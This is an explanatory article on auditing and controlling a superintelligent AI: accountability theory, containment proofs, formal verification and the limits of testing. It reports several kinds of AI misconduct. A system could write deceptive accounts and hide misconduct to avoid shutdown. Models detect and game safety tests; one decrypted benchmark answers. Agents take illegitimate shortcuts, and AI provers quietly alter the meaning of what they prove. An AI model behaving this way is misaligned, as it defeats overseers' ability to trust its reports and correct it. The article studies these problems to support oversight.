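# Holding a superintelligent AI accountable: auditing, control and responsibility

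## What would it mean to hold a superintelligence accountable?

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. As of December 2026, there is no system that people agree is superintelligent. Accountability is a much older idea, used in bookkeeping, government and business. It means that a party with power explains what it did to somebody who can judge the explanation and act on it. Holding a superintelligence accountable poses an unusual difficulty because it would be more capable than everybody judging its explanation.

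In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper from the late 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, along with creativity in science, and left open how anyone would build such an intellect. A chess program that beats every grandmaster falls outside the definition because it can do nothing else. The inclusion of social skills matters a good deal for accountability, because a system that fits the definition would be better than people at persuading, reassuring and working out what an audience wants to hear.

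American government documents now use a similar term, "super intelligence", for AI in general. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the order adopts the definition of AI already in federal law, which roughly covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set, plausibly including a spam filter. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, so the official meaning may change again.

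Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the president's plan as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Less than a week before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a ban on "superintelligence" that used the word for only one type of AI (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A pledge or policy with "super intelligence" in its title therefore need not concern superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. For example, the White House accord that six AI companies signed in September uses the term for AI broadly (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

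### Models, training and agents

Nobody knows how a superintelligence would work internally, but it might well be developed from current AI systems, which are the only ones anyone can study.

In the systems that matter here, the central model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe of arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The weights start out random, and training gives them useful values. The training procedure gives the network some text with the next word hidden, such as "The bank refused the", and the network assigns a probability to every word that could follow. Suppose the hidden word was "loan" and the network gave it a 2% probability. The procedure then calculates, for each weight, whether nudging it up or down would have made "loan" slightly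 more likely, and nudges it that way. After training on trillions of words, the network predicts text very well and has learned a great deal about the world.

In later training, people or other programs score the model's whole answers and its work on whole tasks, and similar nudging makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The developer (the company that trains a model and decides on its release) chooses the data and the scoring but doesn't write the behaviour itself. A high score shows that the output satisfied the graders, but not what inside the model produced it.

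An agent is a model that ordinary software runs in a loop so that it can act. The software passes the model a goal, and the model outputs a command such as "open this file" or "send this payment". The software carries out the command and reports the result, and the model outputs the next command. The loop can run for hours, and one agent can start others. A person still has to decide whether to act on a chatbot's answer, but an agent may send a payment without anyone approving it.

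An investigator can't find out why a trained network did something just by opening it and reading it. In a conventional banking program, a programmer can find the line that refuses a withdrawal when the balance is too low, along with who wrote it, when, and perhaps a comment explaining why. In a trained network, whatever leads to a refusal is spread over a huge number of weights, and the same weights take part in many unrelated behaviours. An inspector with full access could print every weight and still not know why the network refused. Researchers can recover parts of the explanation, but they can't yet produce anything like a readable program.

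People usually call this the "black box" problem. Carnegie Council's *AI accountability* notes that when nobody can explain a decision, it becomes very hard to assign responsibility for it. The same page quotes a complaint that companies often build language models in secret and won't share how they are designed. That is a separate problem and probably the easier one to solve, since a law can force a company to disclose its files. The model's weights would be just as hard to interpret after disclosure.

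### An actor and a forum

Accountability needs a definition too, because people use the word for almost anything they like about an institution. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, compares the popular concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union. He traces the concept to bookkeeping in 1085, when William I of England required property holders to give a count of what they owned and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Today those who govern answer to the governed, but one party still has to account to another. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an *actor* has to explain and justify its conduct to a *forum*, the forum can put questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

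Under this definition, a company that publishes a safety report has been transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular body has to scrutinise the report. An actor that may stay silent whenever it likes isn't accountable either. Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include consequences. Bovens thinks it should, because the possibility of a sanction, even if it is never imposed, separates being held to account from merely handing over information.

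In the later paper *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this arrangement, accountability as a mechanism, from accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an official. An AI system that answered every question candidly would show something of the virtue, but its candor alone would not enable anyone to call it to account.

Bank supervision is a good test case. Suppose a bank has lent heavily against office buildings. It must report those loans to its supervisor, and it explains how it valued the buildings and why it thought the risk acceptable. The supervisor's examiners ask why so many of the valuations date from before rents fell. They compare the answers with payment records and with other banks' reports on similar buildings, and conclude that the bank has understated its losses. The supervisor can then fine the bank, order it to raise more capital or, in the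 extreme case, take away its licence. Such penalties are usually unnecessary, because a bank that expects a bad verdict will change its lending beforehand. Bovens notes that public officials also anticipate judgment in this way.

Bank supervisors miss things, and bankers nearly always know more about their own bank than an examiner does. Supervision still works tolerably well because this gap in knowledge is modest. Supervisors can hire former bankers, an unhappy employee may talk, and the bank wants to stay in business.

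If a superintelligence ran the lending in place of the bank, it might report every loan and every reason truthfully, but those reasons might rest on thousands of faint patterns in the data that no examiner could follow. The examiners could ask for a simpler explanation and would get one, but they would then be judging the simplification rather than the full reasons for the loans.

The account might also be false. A superintelligence would know what examiners check, and if its aims differed from theirs, it could write whatever account they would find most convincing. The checks that catch a dishonest bank depend on records that somebody else made, but a system that runs the lending may well keep those records too. Examiners might not be able to tell an honest account that they half understand from a false one written to satisfy them.

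The last step, consequences, fails differently. A fine means little to a system that owns nothing, and it has no career to lose. People could still modify or delete it. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports that the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders accept this as a real sanction, and so think AI can be accountable even though it lacks the mental states that blame requires. But the sanction works only while people are able to carry it out, and the threat of it may also encourage concealment. A bank that fears losing its licence has a reason to lend carefully and also a reason to hide its bad loans. A superintelligence that preferred to go on running would likewise have reasons both to behave well and to hide its misconduct, and it would be far better than a bank at hiding it.

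None of this is certain to happen. A superintelligence might be honest, patient with its examiners and content to let them switch it off. The steps would then work, at least as far as the examiners could follow them, but they would depend on its goodwill, which supervision is meant to make unnecessary.

### Kinds of responsibility

Many people treat "accountability" and "responsibility" as the same thing, and Bovens points out that French, German, Dutch and several other languages have no separate word for accountability. "Responsibility" itself has several meanings.

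Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent adjust drug orders. The agent reads a dose in micrograms as milligrams, a nurse gives the drug, and the patient is badly hurt. The agent and the nurse are *causally* responsible because their actions led to the injury. This doesn't in itself make them blameworthy, since a storm can cause an injury too. The head pharmacist has *role* responsibility, because checking the agent's changes is part of the job. A manager at the company that sold the agent is *morally* responsible for selling it after seeing two near misses. The hospital is *legally* responsible if local law makes hospitals pay for harm from their equipment, whether or not anybody there was careless. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or remedy it in some other way.

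In this story, the four kinds of responsibility fall on different parties. Without the manager, nobody would have known about the fault or could reasonably have known, and it might be that no one was morally responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Lechterman describes a disagreement about whether accountability requires responsibility. On one prominent view in philosophy, nobody can be accountable for something without being responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum holds instead that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology did, even if they are not responsible for it. Nissenbaum's view seems more workable for AI. If accountability required responsibility, a developer could decline to explain an accident until somebody had proved the developer was at fault, and that proof would usually come from the explanation.

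### Control and accountability

Control is power over what the system does, and accountability is having to answer for it. Some political scientists treat the two as the same. Bovens rejects one such definition, under which an agent is accountable to any principal that can control it, because orders, budgets and financial incentives all steer conduct without anyone having to explain it.

Control over an AI system and accountability for it can exist separately. An engineer who can halt and retrain a system whenever she wants has control, but there is no accountability if she never has to tell anyone what the system did or why she changed it. A dog owner whose dog has slipped its lead and bitten a stranger must answer for the bite, but for the moment cannot control the dog. A developer's executives could similarly have to explain themselves in court over a system they were unable to stop.

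Bovens calls accountability a form of control, but the court has power only over the company. That power may make the company more careful next time, but it gives nobody control of the system that is loose now. Victims might get an explanation and some money while the damage continued. Control without accountability would have a different problem, because everything would depend on the aims of whoever controlled the system.

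It also matters whom the actor answers to. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane found to be highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly accountable to the people its decisions affect. A superintelligence could likewise report faithfully to its developer and to no one else. Even that would be worth having because, as Lechterman observes, an AI system that doesn't answer to its own designers and operators can't realistically answer to anyone else.

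### Four requirements

The chapter *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who divides accountability into tasks: establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and building the means to sanction. These tasks overlap heavily with Bovens's steps. If the actor is a machine that may be cleverer than its judges, the two lists reduce to four things that somebody would have to supply.

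One requirement for accountability is a true record of what the system did. In Bovens's model, an actor gives an account of its conduct and a forum tests that account. A superintelligent system might outwit the test, so the forum needs a record that is reliable whatever the system reports about itself.

A competent judge must then make sense of the record, whether that is a person, an institution or a group of people with AI help. Competence includes having a standard to judge by. Lechterman warns that accountability can check conduct against settled principles but can't supply them, and people don't agree on everything a superintelligence ought to do. He adds that formal mechanisms can still expose egregious wrongdoing without such agreement. Those mechanisms may cover the worst cases, provided the judge can recognise them.

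A verdict on an AI system changes nothing unless someone has the power to correct the system in time, by altering it, restraining it or shutting it down. The body that reaches the verdict need not hold this power. In Bovens's examples, ombudsmen and audit offices expose waste and recommend changes, but parliament has to press for those changes. A body that judges an AI system could likewise be right about it and have no means of acting.

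The remaining requirement is an answerable party. A fine on a bank both corrects the bank and makes it pay. With AI, the correction and the penalty have different targets, because engineers can correct the system but only people and organisations can apologise, compensate or go to prison. Finding the right ones is hard when thousands helped build and run the system. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to handle it. The forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its most senior officer, any member for everything the organisation did, or each person in proportion to their contribution. He considers the last the fairest. Courts and regulators often pursue the organisation anyway, because then they don't have to establish who inside it did what.

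## Can its behaviour be proved safe in advance?

All four requirements would be easier to meet if people could prove, before switching a system on, that it would never do certain things. A proof would also help judges less capable than the system, because checking a proof takes much less ability than finding one. Some computer scientists have argued that a safety proof for a superintelligence is impossible. Their argument starts from a theorem about computer programs that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

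### The halting problem

A program either halts, meaning that it eventually finishes, or runs forever. A program that counts up from 1 and stops at 10 clearly halts, and one that counts up from 1 and stops only when it reaches a negative number clearly doesn't. A harder case is a program that checks each even number from 4 upward and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Anyone who knew whether this program halts would know whether Goldbach's conjecture, unsolved since 1742, is true.

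The halting problem is the task of writing a program, a halt-checker, that correctly determines whether any given program will halt on any given input. Turing proved that nobody can write one. If a halt-checker existed, we could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes a program's text and checks whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. If the halt-checker's answer is "halts", Contrary loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", Contrary halts. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore loops if the halt-checker's answer is that it halts, and halts if the answer is that it loops. The halt-checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

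In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from halting to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never printing the word "attack". No general procedure can decide such a property correctly for every program. Rice's theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as its number of lines, which is easy to count.

### From halting to harm

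Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to superintelligence in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagine a perfect harm-checker, which takes any program and input and determines whether running the program would harm people. A guard could use it to block every harmful run and allow all others, which is what they mean by containment.

To show that no such harm-checker can exist, Alfonseca and colleagues take any program T and write a new program around it, called HaltHarm. HaltHarm first runs T cut off from the outside world, which they assume harms nobody. If T eventually halts, HaltHarm carries out a second instruction, which harms people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches that instruction and so does no harm.

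Now somebody gives HaltHarm to the harm-checker. The answer "harmful" would mean T halts, and "harmless" would mean it doesn't. Since T could be any program, the harm-checker would also be a halt-checker, which Turing proved impossible.

To extend this argument from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program and that it can take at least one harmful action. Predicting the machine's behaviour would then require predicting the behaviour of arbitrary programs, so they conclude that containment is "incomputable". They add that, by Rice's theorem, people may also be unable to decide whether a given machine is superintelligent.

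The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that no single procedure can give the right answer about every program. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people can predict particular programs, and that approximate methods with a small error rate remain possible. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. It also points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable.

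The theorem rules out a harm-checker that is right about every program. A checker can also avoid this limit by approving a program only when it has a proof of safety and rejecting everything else. It would reject some harmless programs, but it need never approve a harmful one. It would reject HaltHarm, which contains an explicit instruction to harm people, rather than approve it on the chance that T never finishes. Drug regulators work in roughly this way. They can't determine whether every possible molecule is safe, but they can keep a drug off the market until its maker has provided enough evidence that it is safe.

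One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples has since become evidence for the other side. A busy beaver is the program that leaves the most marks on its tape among all halting programs of a given size for a very simple kind of computer. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state answer. Even that case was still unsettled in 2021, because nobody had been able to show that about 40 programs run forever. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) settled it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* by establishing whether each of 181,385,789 programs halts. They had no universal method, so they wrote a collection of methods that each dealt with a large family of programs, then proved the remaining 13 cases individually. One of those 13 programs enters its endless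 loop only after more than 10^51 steps.

That is encouraging, but a five-state program is only a table of ten rules, and finding the answer took about forty years. Blanchard and colleagues already know of six-state programs for which deciding whether they halt looks like a hard mathematical problem, and a program with 25 states can run the Goldbach search. A large neural network is far more complicated than any of these.

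The Cambridge researchers also replied that engineers could design a superintelligence not to run arbitrary programs. This reply seems weaker than the comparison with Pythagoras. Today's agents routinely write and run programs, and a superintelligence that couldn't would be much less useful. A better option might be to let the system run any program inside a closed compartment, and to prove that nothing in the compartment can reach, say, the payment system. The proof would then be about the compartment, which is ordinary software.

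Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem concerns only outputs, while a contained machine must also avoid leaking secrets as it works. Two programs can give identical outputs even if one of them briefly writes a secret into memory, where an observer could read it, and then erases it. It therefore remains open whether containment in this fuller sense is decidable. The HaltHarm argument doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, but it assumes that running T is itself harmless, and Fox's example casts doubt on that too.

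Fox still suspects that containment is undecidable, partly because a machine might talk somebody into releasing it. In five experiments, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played the machine in a text chat with a person acting as gatekeeper, and in three he persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out. These results are a good reason to worry about gatekeepers, but they have little to do with what an algorithm can decide. The risk of persuasion also matters for the closed compartment, since a useful system has to send something out of it, even if only advice.

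### Building for proof

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system. They conclude that developers should build systems from parts whose properties are already proved. If every part has a property, and every permitted way of joining parts preserves it, the whole system has it too. For example, one layer of a typical neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always finishes, and so does a stack of a hundred layers, whatever their trained weights.

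If a network always halts and its input has a fixed length, its safety is decidable in principle, because a tester could try every input. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, so 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of plain text, gives about 10^301 inputs, far more than anyone could ever try. For a real network, which has finite size and finite input, the obstacle is therefore the amount of work, and Turing's theorem is barely relevant.

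Melo and colleagues also describe a less demanding approach, in which a filter checks each output and replaces any that breaks a rule with a harmless default. The combined system provably never breaks the rule, whatever the network inside it computes. They note that the main difficulty is writing the rule.

A superintelligence might also rewrite itself, and a safety proof for one version wouldn't cover the next. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system. He then uses Rice's theorem again to prove that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next self-modification. He also argues that having another AI do the checking doesn't help, because an overseer able to check a fully general system would have to be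 fully general itself and would need its own overseer.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting safety certificate. This seems too strong. A system that alternated forever between two versions, each proved safe, would keep changing and still be provably safe. A developer could also build a system that installs a new version only if a fixed checker accepts a proof that it is safe. This rule would exclude any improvement that nobody could prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita fairly treats such arrangements as sacrifices, but a developer could choose to make them.

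### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 a group that included David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed a general approach to building AI systems that come with proofs, which they called guaranteed safe AI. It needs a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the outside world, and a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then has to supply an auditable proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes.

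Suppose an AI system operates the gates of a dam. The world model must predict the water level for any rainfall and gate setting, or at least a range within which the level will stay. The specification might require that the chance of water flowing over the top in any year is below one in a million. The verifier must prove that the system stays within that limit. A government inspector could then check the proof with her own program, without needing to understand how the system makes decisions or trust the company that sold it.

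Verification is hard if the controller is a neural network. There are too many possible inputs to test one by one, so verification tools work with whole ranges. If the water level is between 30 and 31 metres, a tool can calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network's first layer could take. It uses those ranges to calculate ranges for the next layer, and so on up to the output. If every output in the final range is a safe gate setting, the tool has proved that the controller chooses a safe setting for every level between 30 and 31 metres. But the calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, and the error builds up from layer to layer, so the tool often fails to prove that the outputs are safe even when they are. It can then split the input range into smaller pieces and try again, but the number of pieces can grow enormously.

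In 2017 researchers proved some properties of the 300-unit networks in an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Later tools have handled networks with millions of weights, mostly to prove that tiny changes to a picture won't change the label the network gives it. There seems to be nothing comparable for a large language model. One reason is size. Another is that a proof needs a precisely stated property, and nobody has a formula for "doesn't mislead the examiner" as they do for "the label stays the same".

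Much of the criticism is about the world model. Hydrologists understand rivers fairly well and have decades of rainfall records, but a system that designs medicines acts through human bodies, which nobody can model well enough to support a proof of safety. Alfonseca and colleagues raised a version of this problem in 2021. They observed that formal verification works for restricted programs such as train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world, and people would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

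A proof also can't cover effects that the world model leaves out. If the world model contains only water and gates, but the dam's engineers read messages from the controller, the controller could persuade an engineer to do something dangerous without violating anything in the proof. Defenders of the approach can reply that an incomplete world model can still be cautious if it uses wide ranges where knowledge is poor. This works for rain, but the ranges for human reactions might have to be so wide that no useful system would pass.

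Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on the idea through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which Dalrymple launched. One part of the programme was meant to develop a general-purpose workflow for building such systems. In November 2025 the programme's leaders said in an interview that they had stopped choosing a team for that part and were widening their toolkit from the control of physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification (ARIA, 2025). The revised plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, describes tools with which fleets of AI agents could produce formally verified work very quickly. The programme's current page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI, so it doesn't necessarily reflect a judgement on world models. Still, software and hardware are much easier to model than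 a hospital or an economy, because people designed them to follow exact rules.

### Strong provers and weak checkers

Proofs about software and mathematics have become much easier to produce in 2026 because AI systems now write them. Many of these proofs are in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check each step. A fairly small program, called the kernel, checks them by applying a fixed set of rules.

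The kernel can be much less capable than whoever wrote the proof. Suppose someone claims that 8,633 isn't a prime number. Working this out by hand takes a while, but if the claim comes with the equation 89 × 97 = 8,633, a child can check it without knowing how the factors were found or whether the person who found them is honest. Lean proofs can be millions of times longer, but the principle is the same. The kernel would still check every step of a proof written by a superintelligence that wanted to deceive its examiners.

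In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. It released a Lean proof together with the written one (Cook, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, 2026). In October it released 722 more papers of AI-generated mathematics, and about 45% of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

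The same method works on software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such work used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. For a superintelligence, this may be the most useful result so far. People may never be able to prove much about the network itself, but they might prove that the software around it can't send a payment without approval or alter its own records.

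A weak judge can check a proof without knowing how the prover arrived at it. This removes the judge's usual disadvantage. The bank examiner in the previous section, for example, couldn't follow the thousands of faint patterns behind a superintelligence's lending decisions.

The kernel still has to be right. Lean had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a false proof, and the Xena post says it may have others. The post also warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet carried them out systematically for the OpenAI papers. Simple tricks to look for include the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a statement without a proof, and an extra assumption that the prover has slipped in.

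A checked proof may not help people understand why a result is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority, because he hasn't convinced himself by studying them. That may be good enough for a safety inspector, who needs to know that the safeguards will hold but not why.

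### Proving the wrong thing

A checker can confirm that a proof supports a formal statement, but that statement may differ from what people meant. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes between finding some Lean proof of a theorem and faithfully translating a written argument into Lean. An AI system that has to produce code that Lean accepts can succeed by changing the meaning without disclosing it. The paper shows that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof still proves its own formal statement, but it can't serve as a check on the written argument.

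Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. As with the containment theorem, this doesn't stop a person from checking one particular translation. But a mismatch between explanation and proof would matter a great deal in an inquiry, because a superintelligence could give its examiners a readable explanation of its conduct together with a valid formal proof of something else.

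Omissions from a safety specification have more direct consequences. In the hospital example from the previous section, an AI agent read micrograms as milligrams. Suppose the hospital had bought a version with a machine-checked proof that the number in the dose field never exceeds 500. The doctor prescribes 200 micrograms, the agent enters 200 milligrams, and the patient gets a thousand times the right dose. The proof is still correct, because 200 is less than 500, but nobody had thought to include the units in the specification.

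A person can add the units once somebody notices they are missing. Words such as "harm" are much harder to define. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insulting someone, lying to them or trespassing on their property counts as harm, and how likely an injury has to be before a machine should avoid the action. If the threshold is too low, the machine can't do anything. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that somebody has written a perfect set of safety rules, and Melo and colleagues take a similar function as given. Those assumptions are reasonable in a paper on computability, but writing the rules would probably be the hardest part in practice.

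Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, make much the same point about ordinary software in *The proof is in the spec*. They report that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They also think AI is very good at finding bugs through formal verification, because writing a formal description means stating assumptions that people and models had left implicit.

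AI systems could also help to write specifications, but somebody would still have to judge whether a superintelligence's specification captures what people want, which a proof-checking kernel cannot do. Gaps in a specification are also more dangerous with a more capable system, because a superintelligence searching for the best way to reach a goal could quickly find a gap that an ordinary program might never come across. Much of what people would want from such a system, including honesty, has no agreed specification, so developers have to rely on testing.

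## What can tests and inspection reveal about it?

A single failed test proves that a system can fail, but it takes a great many successes to show that it rarely does. Suppose a developer gives an AI agent 3,000 payment tasks and it handles every one properly. The agent may be perfectly safe, or it may misuse one payment in 5,000, in which case it would still get through 3,000 tasks without a mistake more than half the time.

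### The statistics of rare failures

Let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one task. If the tasks are independent, it completes n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually find the value of p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n tasks. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

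After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the agent then takes ten million actions for customers, the test result is still compatible with 10,000 failures. The developer would need about three million clean trials to bring the bound down to one in a million. That's feasible if the tasks are short and a program can mark them, but not if each trial is a week of work inside a simulated company.

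The formula also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of the real ones. An agent that misuses payments only when the finance director is on holiday will pass any number of tests that don't include her absence.

Suppose the agent recognises 99% of the trials as tests and behaves well in all of those, whatever it would do otherwise. Then only about 30 of the 3,000 trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The bound rises to 3/30, or 10%, which would allow a million failures in ten million actions. The developer wouldn't know which 30 trials those were, and the test report would still show 3,000 clean results.

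Recognising a moderate share of the trials would weaken the result only slightly. If the agent recognised half of them as tests, the bound would double to 0.2%. If it recognised 99.9%, only three informative trials would remain, and three successes provide almost no evidence. A superintelligence might well recognise that many, because recognising a test is largely a matter of noticing small details that don't fit.

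Better systems can also be harder to audit, for the purely statistical reason that they give auditors fewer errors to examine. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) studies calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right nine times out of ten when it states 90% confidence. Auditors check this with questions whose answers are known. Wang proves that no method can detect miscalibration about as large as the model's error rate until the test is long enough to contain roughly one error. Measuring the miscalibration accurately with randomly chosen questions takes a much longer test. Its length grows with the square of the improvement, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors needs a test a hundred times as long. If the auditors can choose their questions as they go, ten times as long is enough.

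Wang also proves that nobody can reliably measure calibration without an answer key, even with another AI model as the judge. This is a worst-case result, so a judge that can answer the questions correctly may still work. That exception probably won't help much with a superintelligence, whose most valuable answers would be the ones nobody else could check. None of these formulas apply directly to deception or sabotage, which are different faults from miscalibration.

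### Test awareness

The 99% figure was only an illustration, but models do notice tests, and more often than they used to. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low rate of deception was "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by an Apollo researcher (Hobbhahn, 2025), put test awareness at 1–2% in the earlier Sonnet 3.7 and at 20.6% in some experimental models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

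BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking this test and decrypted the answers.

Knowing that it is being tested doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, two OpenAI researchers, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions. For example, a model that mistakes a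 safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

In a small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 behaved better when told it was being tested, which is the more familiar result. On a task built to tempt it, the model took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment. The added line also includes what the benchmark measures, so the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a test's apparent purpose matters more than the bare fact of being tested.

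Anthropic tried to measure test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 by having an AI investigator use tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge model then scored each transcript from the company's automated behavioural audits. The judge found that in 43% of transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a specific choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes these numbers from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, and criticises the card for giving little idea of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

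If testers threw out 43% of 3,000 clean trials, 1,710 would be left and the bound would rise only to about 0.18%. Current tests therefore still provide useful evidence if the tools catch most cases of recognition, but nobody has a good way to check whether they do.

One response is to make tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers take real conversations from a recent product, remove identifying details, keep the opening of each and let the new model continue it. The resulting test should be difficult to distinguish from ordinary use, because most of the text comes from ordinary use. The method is less suited to a superintelligence, because people would presumably trust it with decisions they had never given to an earlier model, and there would be no old conversations about those decisions to replay.

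Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, instead propose making real use look more like a test. They worry about a model that behaves well unless it is confident that nobody is testing it. If ordinary work contained enough of the oddities found in tests, such a model might never become confident. The idea takes little effort and might help for a while, but it depends on people being able to disguise real use well enough to fool the model.

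*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* raises a deeper objection to relying on any measure of how realistic a test seems. To check such a measure, researchers need to know how the model behaves in real use, which is what they hoped to predict. They can collect that data after releasing a chatbot and correct their mistakes, but they might not get the chance with a system that could do irreversible damage.

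### Who seems to be asking

An AI model might behave better when it recognises the person testing it, just as a chef might cook a better meal for a restaurant critic they recognise. Coding assistants often give the model the user's email address, and some models can identify certain authors from their writing alone. In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the research lab Transluce in 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether knowing who the user is changes what a model does.

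One study tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, other celebrities, and ordinary Americans. The model was given tasks in which the user's identity shouldn't matter. It predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded other answers, and responded to requests that might or might not be harmful.

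Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI people than with ordinary users, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. These average differences are tiny, but the differences for some individuals were much larger. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to do so. Of 24 models from six families, 22 expressed less confidence with Askell than with ordinary users.

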